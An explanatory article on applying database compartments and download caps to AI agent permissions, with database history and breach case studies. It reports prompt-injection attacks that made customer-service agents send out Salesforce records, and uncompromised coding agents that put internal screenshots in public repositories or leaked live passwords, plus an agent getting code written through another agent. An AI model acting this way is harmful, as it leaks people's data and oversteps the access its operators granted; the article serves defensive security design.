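# Compartments and download limits for AI agents: does database security carry over to agent permissions?

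## What can a tool-using AI agent reach, and how does it cause harm?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing and calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that queries a database, reads a file or sends an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle incidents, and most of these jobs need access to systems that hold private data. An agent that goes wrong can leak that data or damage those systems, as far as its permissions allow.

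Human users have long posed the same problem for databases. A clerk can turn malicious, and a thief can log in as an honest clerk. Database security traditionally limits the damage by dividing the data into compartments, so that each user can open only some of it, and by capping how much any one user can take. Security teams now want both limits for agents. Whether these limits carry over depends a good deal on how an agent gets at data.

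### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) defines agents as models that act for a user by calling tools in a loop. Customer support is a typical use. Anthropic's December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*, lists tools that a support agent could use to fetch customer data and order history, issue refunds and update tickets.

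Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers support email, with three tools: look up an account, look up an order, send an email. A customer writes to ask where a parcel is. That starts a session, meaning one run of the agent from the request to the finish. In the cycle that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out for developers, it goes like this:

1. The shop's application sends the model the customer's email, the shop's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and a description of each tool.
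2. The model outputs a structured request to call the account lookup with the customer's address.
3. The application runs the lookup against the customer database and gets the account record back.
4. The application sends the model everything from before, plus the model's own request and the record.
5. The model outputs its next request, first for an order lookup and later for an email send. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model outputs a final answer instead of a tool call.

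Permissions apply at step 3. The model only produces a request, which ordinary software can carry out or refuse. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule that the model's output should be treated as one input to the decision about whether to allow an action, never as the decision itself.

The application resends everything at step 4 because the model otherwise keeps nothing from one request to the next. The context window is the text the model can refer to while generating a response, and Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The window holds the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email and the records from every lookup together, unless the application clears or summarizes the older ones. On Anthropic's current models, it holds up to a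 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a customer record takes 200 tokens, about 5,000 records fit. An agent that can run code may not need that room, since it can copy a whole table to a file without reading it.

Anything in the agent's context window can end up in anything it writes. If one session handles two customers, one customer's record can turn up in the reply to the other. A stranger's email also sits in the same stream of text as the shop's instructions. Developers train models to give the shop's text priority over the stranger's, but Christodorescu and colleagues describe this kind of separation as "probabilistic at best".

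### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can reach everything that its tools and credentials allow it to read or change. The tools determine which operations it can perform, and the credential (the password, key or token that the application presents at step 3) determines which data it can perform them on. The credential can belong to the agent, to one person or to many people.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, puts the agent with its own account at one end of a spectrum. That account isn't tied to a person and does one job. Anthropic's incident-response agent started out with such an account. At first it could only read production logs, use the Slack messaging service and draft a document. The shop could give its support agent such an account too. But nobody knows which customer will write next, so in the simplest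 design the account can read every customer's record, although each session needs only one.

At the other end of Clinton's spectrum, the agent works under a person's login and can reach whatever that person can. A support worker who asks an agent to tidy an inbox may also have given it access to the order system and the payroll portal. Agents often get this access through an OAuth token, which lets an application act for a user without the user's password. Tokens have limits, called scopes, but these are crude. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope that permits sending email does not specify the recipient or the task. Clinton worries most about the middle of the spectrum, where an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person is not watching, and nobody can say afterwards who was responsible.

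The loosest arrangement is a single account or key that many users and programs share. The key alone grants access, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one, and its logs show only a generic key. Any per-user limit then treats everyone sharing the key as one user.

The shop's customers don't fit any of this very well, because they have no database account. A customer who cannot query the customer table sends an email, and a program that can query it acts on the email. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

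### Three routes to harm

Prompt injection exploits the confused deputy directly. An attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For *AgentFlayer*, researchers at the security company Zenity tested this on an agent similar to the shop's, a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The replica read every email in an inbox and could look up customers in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. One email made it send the researchers a complete file of account owners. Another made it fetch and send dozens of Salesforce records, as many as one email would hold. Neither attack would have required anyone at the receiving company to click on anything.

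Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix that April. Judging by Zenity's tests, the fix was mainly a filter for malicious text. A filter doesn't reduce what the agent can reach, so an attacker who finds wording that gets past it can reach just as much as before. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes a similar problem on Salesforce's platform the following year. Zenity researchers typed instructions into a public sales-enquiry form, which created a customer record. When one of Salesforce's own agents later processed the record, it sent out company names and deal sizes through a channel that Salesforce's link controls did not block. Salesforce closed that channel in August 2026. The researchers noted that they could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach".

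Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it is hard for agents to ignore instructions in the material they read, because they need some of that material to do their work. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool, and the documentation changes what the agent does. An agent summarizing one bug report may find that the report depends on another, and usefully decide to summarize both. An injection attack works by the same mechanism, but differs in where the text came from and how far it moves the agent from its task. Models are getting better at resisting injection. Clinton reports that success rates keep falling, but not to zero, and the case for limiting agents' access rests on the attacks that still succeed.

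A thief who steals an agent's credentials can bypass the model. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, to take large amounts of data from Salesforce. The campaign lasted about ten days, and Google's threat analysts told CyberScoop that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. In its first alert, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the application but, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), did not mention that tokens had already been stolen. The thieves did not need to trick the chatbot, because they could present its tokens directly to Salesforce. A careful system prompt or a short tool list does not help in such a case, because both are part of the agent's software, which the thief is not running. Only limits that the data's owner enforces on the token itself still apply.

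An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, has a separate category for uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality or integrity of data. In the largest recent example, developers asked coding agents to prove that a fix to a user interface worked. The agents worked from the command line, where GitHub, the code-hosting site, offers no way to attach an image to a proposed change, so some of them put screenshots in public repositories. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Glow Labs found over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organizations, including customer billing records. When Glow Labs recreated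 the situation with a test version of Minesweeper, the agent reasoned that the images had to be hosted somewhere else and created a public repository for them.

These agents were trying to finish the job, as was the coding assistant described in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026). When it could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords.

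A milder case shows how an agent's reach can grow without anyone granting it new permissions. In November 2025 Anthropic moved its incident-response agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause and, with no human on hand, messaged a second agent over Slack to ask for a code fix. The first agent had no permission to write code, but it was allowed to post in Slack, and the second agent could write code. A human reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton regards the episode as a success for the controls, which seems fair. Still, a list of the first agent's reach based only on its own three tools would have omitted its ability to get code written by asking another agent.

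### Reach and amount

Least privilege is the principle that a user or program gets only the permissions its job needs. An agent's job changes from one request to the next, and so do the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Within GitLab, the agent needs only that issue's page and comment box. A compartment is a part of the data or tools that requires its own permission to open. A shop might keep order records, payment details and staff files in separate compartments and give its support agent access only to the order records.

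Both of these restrict what an agent can reach. A download limit caps how much one database user can query, read or export at once or in a given period. An access ceiling is the same kind of cap for an agent. The shop could count access over one session, a task tree (a task and all the sub-agents and sub-tasks it starts) or a whole group of agents.

The two kinds of limit do different work, and some arithmetic makes the difference plain. Say the shop has 200,000 customers and the agent's account can read them all. Call that reach *N*. A ceiling lets each session read *c* records, and an attacker manages to hijack *s* sessions. The attacker then gets at most

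min(*N*, *c* × *s*)

records. With a ceiling of five, one hostile email costs the shop five records, which is tolerable. A thousand hostile emails cost it up to 5,000, unless something also counts across sessions. Now suppose that the shop restricts reach, so that a session can open only the account of whoever sent the email. The attacker, writing from their own address, can hijack as many sessions as they like and steal their own record each time.

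On those numbers narrow reach looks far better, and it probably is when the job is narrow. But many jobs need broad access. An agent that compiles a monthly sales report has to read every order, so compartments can't keep it away from that data. Almost the only protection left is a cap on the amount of data, or on what may leave the organization. In Zenity's attack, the agent could reach every record its Salesforce connection covered, and the only such cap was accidental. The size of an email limited the loss to roughly 100 rows from a knowledge file per message, but the attacker could have sent another message.

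Counting records has its own weakness, because records differ in value. Clinton measures an agent's "blast radius", the damage that one failure can do, as scope times severity, and a ceiling limits only scope. The assistant that leaked live passwords would have done serious harm under almost any ceiling. The screenshot leak spread 13,000 images over more than 900 repositories, an average of about 14 each, which no sensible download limit would have flagged. Some organizations leaked far more than others, though. Markovic reports that more than a dozen agents at one software vendor uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week, and a ceiling on the group's total might have caught that. A rule against creating public repositories would have stopped most of the leak, including the small uploads. Such a rule also limits an agent's reach, which includes what the agent can change.

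In their review, Surapani and colleagues find many existing mechanisms for deciding whether an agent may make a particular call, but they identify limits on what an agent accumulates over many permitted calls as one of the two main gaps that nobody has closed. The older limits were developed for people, who read slowly and mostly do one thing at a time. Which of them still limit the damage when the user is an agent?

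## How do databases divide data into compartments?

Once many people kept files on the same computer, it needed a way to decide who could open which files. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) drew eight design principles from experience with such systems. Two of these principles matter most here.

The principle of least privilege gives each user and program only the permissions it needs. This limits the harm from accidents and leaves investigators fewer programs to check after a misuse. The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, which works only if the system can reliably identify who is asking. Reusing the result of an earlier check saves time but is risky, because an administrator may have withdrawn the permission since.

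Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guard at the door. Military systems, investment firms and ordinary business databases differ mainly in what the guard checks before allowing access.

### Clearance and need-to-know

A secret clearance does not entitle a soldier to read every secret document. The soldier's job must also require it, a condition that the military calls need-to-know. The best-known formal version is the Bell-LaPadula model of the 1970s, which Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), summarize. Each document has a classification, such as "secret", and a set of categories. Each person has a clearance and a set of categories that the job covers. The person may read the document only if

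clearance ≥ classification, and the document's categories ⊆ the person's categories.

Under the second condition, the reader must hold every category on the document. Saltzer and Schroeder give the business example of a file of prices for an unreleased product, which belongs to both a "pricing policy" and a "new product line" compartment. A manager with access only to the pricing compartment cannot open the file, no matter how senior they are.

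Besides restricting reading, the Bell-LaPadula model blocks writing data to any place that has fewer labels than the data. Otherwise, someone who holds both categories could copy the file into a folder marked only "pricing policy". Saltzer and Schroeder worried more about borrowed programs than about disobedient staff. A company that buys a file-sorting program has to let it read the files, and usually cannot be sure that it doesn't make an illicit copy. Under the write rule, the program can read the data but cannot put it anywhere that outsiders can read. An AI agent is a borrowed program in much the same way. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that anyone could confine a program completely, since it might send information out in subtler ways, such as by varying how heavily it uses the computer's memory.

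### When past reading decides

Brewer and Nash considered a different kind of user, a market analyst who advises companies. The analyst may know the private plans of a bank and an oil company, but not those of two rival oil companies. A fixed label on each file cannot enforce this rule, because the analyst may open either oil company's file at the start and loses access to the other only after doing so.

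Their system sorts files by company, and companies into "conflict of interest classes" of competitors. It also keeps a table, *N*, with a row for every user and a column for every file, and sets the entry *N*(*u*, *r*) to true once user *u* has opened file *r*. The system grants a request if the file concerns a company whose files the user has already opened, or if the user has opened nothing in that company's conflict class. For a new analyst it goes like this:

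| Request | Companies already opened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil Company-A | none | granted |
| Bank-A | Oil Company-A | granted |
| Oil Company-B | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | refused |
| Another file on Oil Company-A | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | granted |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B, the system would have refused access to Oil Company-A instead. Brewer and Nash illustrate why access history matters with an employee who falls ill. A manager wants a colleague to take over the files, but the colleague's clearance and categories don't record what that person has already read, so nobody can tell from them whether the handover would violate the Chinese Wall policy.

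Copying can leak data under this policy too. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another on Oil Company-B and Bank-A. If the first copies Oil Company-A's data into the bank's file, the second can read a competitor's secrets. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a company's files only if they can read no other company's files, except for data disguised to hide which company it came from. If this rule is taken literally, an analyst with two clients can write to neither client's files. Sandhu (1992) responded in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* with a way to enforce the policy using a lattice, an ordered system of labels like the military one.

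The policy also requires more staff. A firm that covers five rival carmakers needs at least five analysts, and if all five have opened Oil Company-A's files, none of them can work on Oil Company-B.

Brewer and Nash insist that the access record must follow the human user, not the program. Otherwise a user could open one oil company's files in one program and its rival's in another. Anyone applying the rule to agents would have to decide whether the record restarts with each session. The rule depends on what a user has already accessed, so it is the closest of the classic designs to an access ceiling. But it restricts access by company rather than by number of files, so an analyst who has opened one file on Oil Company-A may read all the others.

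### Roles, views and rows

Most business databases control access with roles. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to everyone who does a certain job. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for certain flights. The reservation clerk might be able to look up any booking by name, but not list all the passengers on a flight.

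Permissions can also apply to columns. In an example from *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, ordinary users can read everyone's name and phone number but not the column of scrambled passwords. The database rejects any request they make for the whole table.

Restricting rows used to take more work. Administrators could create a view, a stored query that users treat as a table, and have the application filter it. *Announcing Row-Level Security in Azure SQL Database* shows the usual form, a query on a sales view that ends with a condition naming the employee who is asking. The filter is part of the application's query, so if a programmer leaves it out, the query returns everyone's rows.

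Row-level security is a database feature that shows each user only the rows a rule allows. The filter sits in the database, next to the data. Suppose the shop with the support agent also sells to companies, and each company has an account manager:

| manager | company | credit_limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alice | Birch | 5,000 |
| alice | Dunmore | 12,000 |
| bob | Elm Foods | 8,000 |
| carol | Harrow | 20,000 |

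In PostgreSQL, the shop's administrator can restrict managers to their own accounts with two commands:

```
ALTER TABLE accounts ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_accounts ON accounts
    USING (manager = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` stands for the database account that has logged in. Alice logs in as `alice` and asks for everything:

```
SELECT company, credit_limit FROM accounts;
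```

The database checks each row against the rule before it applies almost any condition from her query. It returns two rows, Birch and Dunmore. If she adds `WHERE manager = 'bob'`, she gets an empty result and no error message, as if Bob had no accounts. She also can't change Bob's rows or add new ones in his name.

If the administrator turns on row-level security but forgets to create a policy, PostgreSQL shows ordinary users no rows. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended defaults of this kind. People soon notice when a mistake locks them out, but one that gives them too much access can stay hidden.

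Everything in this example depends on Alice logging in to the database as herself. Many applications don't work that way. Employees log in to the application, and the application connects to the database through one shared account, say `shop_app`. What Alice sees then depends on how the developers set up that account:

| Connection to the database | Rows Alice gets |
| --- | --- |
| As `alice` | Birch, Dunmore |
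| As `shop_app`, with the same rule | none |
| As `shop_app`, with an extra rule that lets it see everything | all four |
| As the account that owns the table | all four |
| As `shop_app`, with a rule that uses a name the application supplies | Birch, Dunmore, if the application supplies "alice" |

If the application connects to the database as `shop_app`, the same rule shows Alice no rows, because no row lists `shop_app` as its manager. The developers notice immediately, and the quickest fix is to let `shop_app` see every row, which removes the compartments. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from the rule, so an application that connects as the owner can already see every row.

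The last line of the table is the proper fix. Microsoft's *Limiting access to data using row-level security* (2016) recommends it for SQL Server, Microsoft's database. The application records the real user's name in the database session, and the rule compares each row with that name. This restores the compartments for honest use, but the database relies on the application to give the right name. An attacker who controls the application, or an agent that can set the name itself, can claim to be Bob and then Carol. Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* mentions a stricter option, in preview, that exchanges the user's login token so that the application acts on that user's behalf.

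Microsoft intends row-level security for settings where an application controls which queries a user can run. People who write their own queries can sometimes learn about hidden rows indirectly. PostgreSQL, for instance, does not apply row-level security when it checks that a value is unique. Suppose the accounts table also held email addresses and allowed each address only once. Alice could try to add an account of her own with a certain address, and if that address was already in a row she cannot see, she would learn this from the error. She would learn very little from each attempt, but an agent that writes its own queries could make a great many.

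### The diplomatic cables

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army private working in intelligence in Iraq, passed a huge collection of State Department cables (messages between embassies and Washington) to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. The cables were in a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the State Department set it up in 2006 and connected it to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret material. *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), the Defense Department's evidence to the Senate, puts the number of SIPRNet users in that department at 400,000 to 500,000, all of whom needed a secret clearance.

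So the network enforced the clearance half of the military rule, but it hardly enforced need-to-know for the cables. Some SIPRNet sites had passwords, but anyone on the network could search the cable database. Desmedt and Shaghaghi (2016), in *Function-Based Access Control (FBAC)*, note that Manning used her own credentials and copied the files to a CD.

*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012) is the transcript of a March 2011 hearing of the Senate's homeland security committee. Senator Susan Collins said the leak involved some 260,000 cables and 90,000 intelligence reports, with more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months. She also asked why a private could open cables about countries unrelated to the private's work.

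Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's head of management, replied that his department could not decide which private or lieutenant in each of 65 agencies should see which cable. It gave the cables to an agency, which was responsible for controlling its own people's access. The Defense Department did not set those limits either. Thomas Ferguson, one of its intelligence officials, told the committee that the department had knowingly taken a risk so that staff in war zones could find and move information quickly.

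A regional compartment would probably have kept most of the 250,000 or so cables in the database out of Manning's reach, even though an analyst in Iraq would have needed cables from several posts. Kennedy said that the department reported from 265 posts around the world, which comes to an average of roughly 940 cables per post, though the number surely varies a lot. Takai and Ferguson were more cautious about roles in general. They wrote that roles can keep a financial analyst away from intelligence reports, but that a general intelligence analyst still needs "enormous amounts of data" to do the job.

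In November 2010, the State Department disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet on Patrick Kennedy's recommendation and with the White House's approval, according to Time's *State Pulls the Plug On SIPRNet*. Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, explains that the cables stayed available on a second, more restricted network, and that the department kept sending them to more than 65 agencies based on needs the agencies had listed. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that those other routes had carried 2.4 million cables over the period in which the department posted 250,000 to SIPRNet. In April 2012 the database was still largely closed to SIPRNet users, according to a trade report shared by the mailing list Information Security News.

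The Defense Department concentrated on stopping people from carrying data away. By the time of the hearing, it had disabled copying to discs and other removable media on about 88% of its SIPRNet machines and put the rest under strict controls, such as requiring two people to make a copy. It also began issuing smart cards to 500,000 users so that each site could identify who was requesting data and eventually check their role.

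### What tight compartments cost

The openness that Manning exploited was deliberate. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that agencies' failure to share what they knew had hampered efforts to detect and possibly prevent the attacks. Congress then passed laws to break down "stovepipes", the officials' term for agencies' closed stores of information. At the 2011 hearing, Collins repeated the principle behind that effort, that "need to share" must replace "need to know". The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, warned against a sweeping response to a problem that required a precise one.

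Lieberman and Collins could point to two recent failures to share information. A terrorism task force knew that an army major had been in touch with a terrorist suspect, but did not tell the Army before he shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in November 2009. A US embassy in Africa received a credible warning about the man who tried to blow up an airliner that Christmas Day, but the warning did not reach the National Counterterrorism Center in time to put him on the No Fly List.

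These cases support the complaint about compartments less well than the senators suggested. By late 2009, hundreds of thousands of people had been able to search the cable database for about three years. In both cases, somebody had the crucial information and didn't pass it to the people who needed it, and giving half a million users search access does little to fix that. Some of the openness may also have been unnecessary. Ferguson said staff could still move data as fast as before under the two-person rule and with shared copying stations. That was the department's own view, only months after the change, but it suggests that limits on copying need not slow the work much.

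Kennedy's department was considering a search page that would show a cable's subject line but not its text, as a compromise between open and closed access. An analyst in another agency could learn that a relevant cable existed and then request it through that agency's own channels. This would address a weakness of compartments, since people cannot ask for something they don't know about.

Compartments also take work to administer. Takai and Ferguson expected that listing the many roles in their department and deciding what each should see would be difficult. Desmedt and Shaghaghi describe how companies that try this can end up with a "role explosion", in which almost every job needs its own set of permissions. They also argue that strict limits stop an organization from doing its ordinary work, so it ends up trusting people with more access than they need.

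### What a compartment guarantees

A well-built compartment prevents a user from directly reading data outside it, as long as the system checks every access and correctly identifies the account making the request. The same limit applies to a thief with the user's password or an attacker who has tricked the user's software, even if nobody detects the attack.

Permission to enter a compartment gives access to all the data inside. Saltzer and Schroeder compared data under a single permission to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. Desmedt and Shaghaghi call this an "open sesame" approach. Besides Manning, they cite an employee of the British tax authority who copied 25 million people's records onto discs and mailed the discs, which went missing. The employee's permission to access the records made no distinction between reading one and copying them all.

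Desmedt and Shaghaghi would add the operation to the permission, so that the system checks the user, the data and the operation together. An official could then search a confidential file for a name and learn whether it occurs, without being able to read or copy the rest. This limits what each request reveals, but the official could presumably make ten thousand searches. Row-level security also doesn't limit how much of the permitted data a user can retrieve. If Alice managed 50,000 accounts instead of two, the shop's rule would let a single query return all 50,000, whether it came from Alice or from someone who had stolen her password.

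## How do bulk-download limits work, and have they stopped thefts?

Download limits could keep Alice, or a thief with her password, from taking all 50,000 of her accounts at once. But software companies built many of these limits to stop one user from slowing down a database or running up a bill. The limits are set in units that suit those purposes, and some of those units are a poor measure of theft.

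### What the limits count

The simplest cap limits the number of rows in one answer. MySQL, another widely used database, has a setting for this, `sql_select_limit`, but it is only a convenience, because users can change it during a session or override it by putting a row limit in the query. A row cap can limit a thief only if it is enforced somewhere the user can't change it, such as in the program that passes queries to the database.

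MySQL also lets an administrator cap the number of queries:

```
ALTER USER 'alice' WITH MAX_QUERIES_PER_HOUR 100;
```

After 100 queries, the database refuses Alice's requests for the rest of the hour. It counts queries across all her connections, so opening a second one doesn't raise her limit. The default is zero, which means no limit. For a shared account such as `shop_app`, the administrator has to set the limit high enough for everyone who uses the account. A query for 50,000 rows counts the same as a query for one row.

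Other limits cap how much data the database reads to answer queries. Oracle's `LOGICAL_READS_PER_SESSION` setting caps the blocks of storage read during one login session. Google's BigQuery can charge customers by the amount of data their queries read, and lets them cap that amount per query or per user each day.

The amount of data a query reads can differ greatly from the amount it returns. If an analyst asks BigQuery for the average value of a billion orders, the service reads a billion numbers, about 8 GB, and returns one. If a thief asks for the email addresses of 200,000 customers, at 25 bytes each, the service reads about 5 MB and returns nearly all of it. A cap of 5 GB read per query would therefore block the analyst's harmless request but allow the theft.

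Some organizations cap the size of the files that users can export. Others only send an alert when someone takes an unusual amount, and a person decides what to do. Salesforce sells an add-on that lets administrators either block the export of an oversized report or have someone notified.

Say each of Alice's 50,000 accounts takes up a kilobyte, so that the whole set is 50 MB. A thief with her password could get all of it under any one of these limits:

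| Limit | How the thief gets all 50,000 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| 100 rows per result | 500 queries |
| 100 queries per hour | one query for everything |
| 1 GB read per day | one query, which reads 50 MB |
| 5 MB per exported file | ten files |
| Alert above 10,000 rows a day | one query, finished before anyone reads the alert |

The row cap and the query cap together limit the thief to at most 10,000 accounts an hour, so stealing them all takes five hours. A cap on how many different accounts Alice can open in a day could be much tighter. If she normally opens 30 a day and the cap is 60, the theft would take more than two years.

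That works because Alice normally uses only a small part of what she is allowed to read. Manning's case was similar. Manning made more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months, which is over 4,000 a day and far more than an analyst could read. A cap of 300 a day would have kept the total below 20,000 and still left an analyst plenty to read, though it might have been too low for an analyst who needed to search the whole collection by computer.

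Even a cap on records counts every record equally. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users, with pseudonyms in place of their user identifiers (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*). Journalists identified one woman from the content of her queries. The release averaged roughly 30 queries per user, so a cap of 30 rows would let a thief take one typical user's whole history, or a single query from each of 30 users.

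In their own study, the team tried to identify people in anonymised search data that Google has to share with rival search engines under EU law. They looked for 98,501 people, using public information such as the conferences they had attended, and found 0.094% of them, or about 93. Each match took three hours of work on average and cost €105. The team judged the overall risk insignificant. But a limit on rows or bytes would count the queries that identified those 93 people the same way as harmless queries, such as weather searches.

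### Equifax

When a download limit stops a theft partway, a public inquiry rarely follows, so most well-documented cases are ones where limits were missing or failed. These cases can show which limit might have helped, but not how often limits succeed.

In 2017, thieves took personal data on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, a US credit bureau. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reconstructs the theft from Equifax's documents and interviews with its officials. The attackers broke in through a website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. The site used three databases. In these systems, the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into 48 other databases, which were unrelated to the site.

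Over about 76 days, the attackers ran about 9,000 queries, only some of which returned personal data. They sent the results out in small increments over encrypted connections, so the transfers looked like ordinary web traffic.

Equifax officials told GAO that the company had not limited how often anyone could query the databases, and that 9,000 queries was many more than normal operations would need. They also cited four broader failures: a missed software flaw, monitoring that did not work, databases that were not separated from each other, and the exposed passwords. GAO did not test Equifax's controls itself.

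An hourly query limit may not have helped much. The 9,000 queries over 76 days average about 118 a day, or five an hour, and a public website probably sends its own databases many more than that. The officials' comparison makes more sense for the 48 unrelated databases, since the site presumably had no reason to query them. But a limit of zero queries is the same as a compartment, and Equifax's mistake there was leaving the passwords where the attackers could find them.

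A cap on the number of rows each query can return looks more useful. The attackers got data on at least 16,000 people per query on average, whereas a dispute normally concerns one person. If each query could have returned data on at most 100 people, the same 9,000 queries would have yielded data on at most 900,000 people, less than 1% of the actual loss. To get all the data, the attackers would have needed nearly 1.5 million queries, or about 19,000 a day, and a limit on query frequency might well have stopped them.

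Because the attackers took the data in small increments, a cap on the size of each outgoing transfer would not have stopped them. A daily cap on the total data leaving the website's servers could have worked, even with encrypted traffic, because encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its approximate size. That cap would also have applied to all the stolen passwords combined, whereas a separate limit for each account would have given the attackers a new allowance with every extra password.

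Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for malicious activity, but it let encrypted traffic through uninspected because its digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. On July 29, 2017, an administrator replaced the certificate and then recognized signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the website offline the next day. Monitoring had missed the attackers for two and a half months, but it caught them quickly once it was running. A hard cap inside the databases would not have depended on that certificate, although somebody would have had to set it up and keep it switched on.

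### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that gives approved researchers around the world access to health data on half a million British volunteers, with names and addresses removed. In April 2026 it learned from an anonymous email that someone was offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. A minister told Parliament that there were three listings, and that at least one appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Hansard, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026). Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

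The minister, Ian Murray, told members of Parliament that this was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation". A board committee's investigation, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June, suggests otherwise. In one of the three cases, a postgraduate who was not registered for the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The charity was still investigating the third. It relied heavily on the Chinese hospitals' accounts of what happened and had few ways to check them. By those accounts, at least two of the cases involved impersonation, which download limits are partly meant to guard against.

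Since 2024, most researchers have had to analyse the data on UK Biobank's cloud platform. The charity marked the data files as non-downloadable but let researchers download their results, which they need for publication. It believes that the people behind the listings modified the data and exported the new files, which did not carry the mark. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows researchers to take out only summaries such as totals and graphs, with no information about individuals, but no person or program checked the contents of files before researchers downloaded them.

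The Bell-LaPadula model's write rule would have closed this gap, but it would also have stopped researchers from exporting any results. For such a system to be useful, someone has to inspect each result and approve it for export. UK Biobank calls this an output check, or an airlock.

UK Biobank first responded with a download limit. On the day of Murray's statement, its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a "strict limit on the size of files" that researchers could take off the platform, but gave no figure. Staff would also monitor all exports daily for suspicious behaviour, he wrote in *A message to our participants*. UK Biobank suspended all access to the platform while it set up these measures, and told researchers to expect it back in the first part of May. It did not expect to have an automated output check until around the end of the year, so it seems to have planned at first to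 reopen with only the size limit and the monitoring.

By June that plan had changed. The investigation concluded that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs, by hand if necessary. Collins had described the size limit as "severely limiting" what people could take, but the committee wanted to prevent any future download of data about individual participants. In 2025 UK Biobank had already agreed with the government and NHS England not to put family doctors' records on the platform without output checks.

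File size is also a poor way to distinguish results from stolen data. A table with ten facts about each of 500,000 people, at five characters per fact, is only 25 MB. A legitimate study that tests ten million genetic variants for a link to a disease would produce a 500 MB results file if each variant took one 50-character line. That is twenty times the size of the stolen table, so a size limit that blocked the theft would block the study too. A thief could also evade the limit by splitting the table into small files, unless the platform added up each account's exports over time.

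An output check examines a file's contents, which is a better test but takes much more work. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their exports by hand would take around 80 full-time staff. The automated version will use AI to determine whether a file contains results or participant data. Its success will depend on how well it detects participant data deliberately disguised as results.

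The closure lasted far longer than planned. Researchers told UK Biobank about missed or threatened thesis deadlines and project milestones. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, Collins (2026) set out a phased reopening from September and extended every project by six months. At first, researchers could run analyses but not download any results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in 2026, and an automated one by early 2027. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, reopening also required outside security experts to vouch for the platform and the public bodies that supply health records to be satisfied with it.

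In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could access the platform again. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November 13, says the platform had passed an independent security review by October 22 but was still waiting for approval from the government and health-data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on December 16, describes the dataset as reopening in stages. Neither source gives the date researchers regained access.

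These controls apply only to data still on the platform. For twelve years, UK Biobank normally sent researchers copies of the data. The June investigation found that about 1,500 institutions could download data before the 2024 change, and that about 700 had not confirmed deleting it. A thief who finds one of those copies can take all of it without using the platform, so UK Biobank also has to follow up on the deletions.

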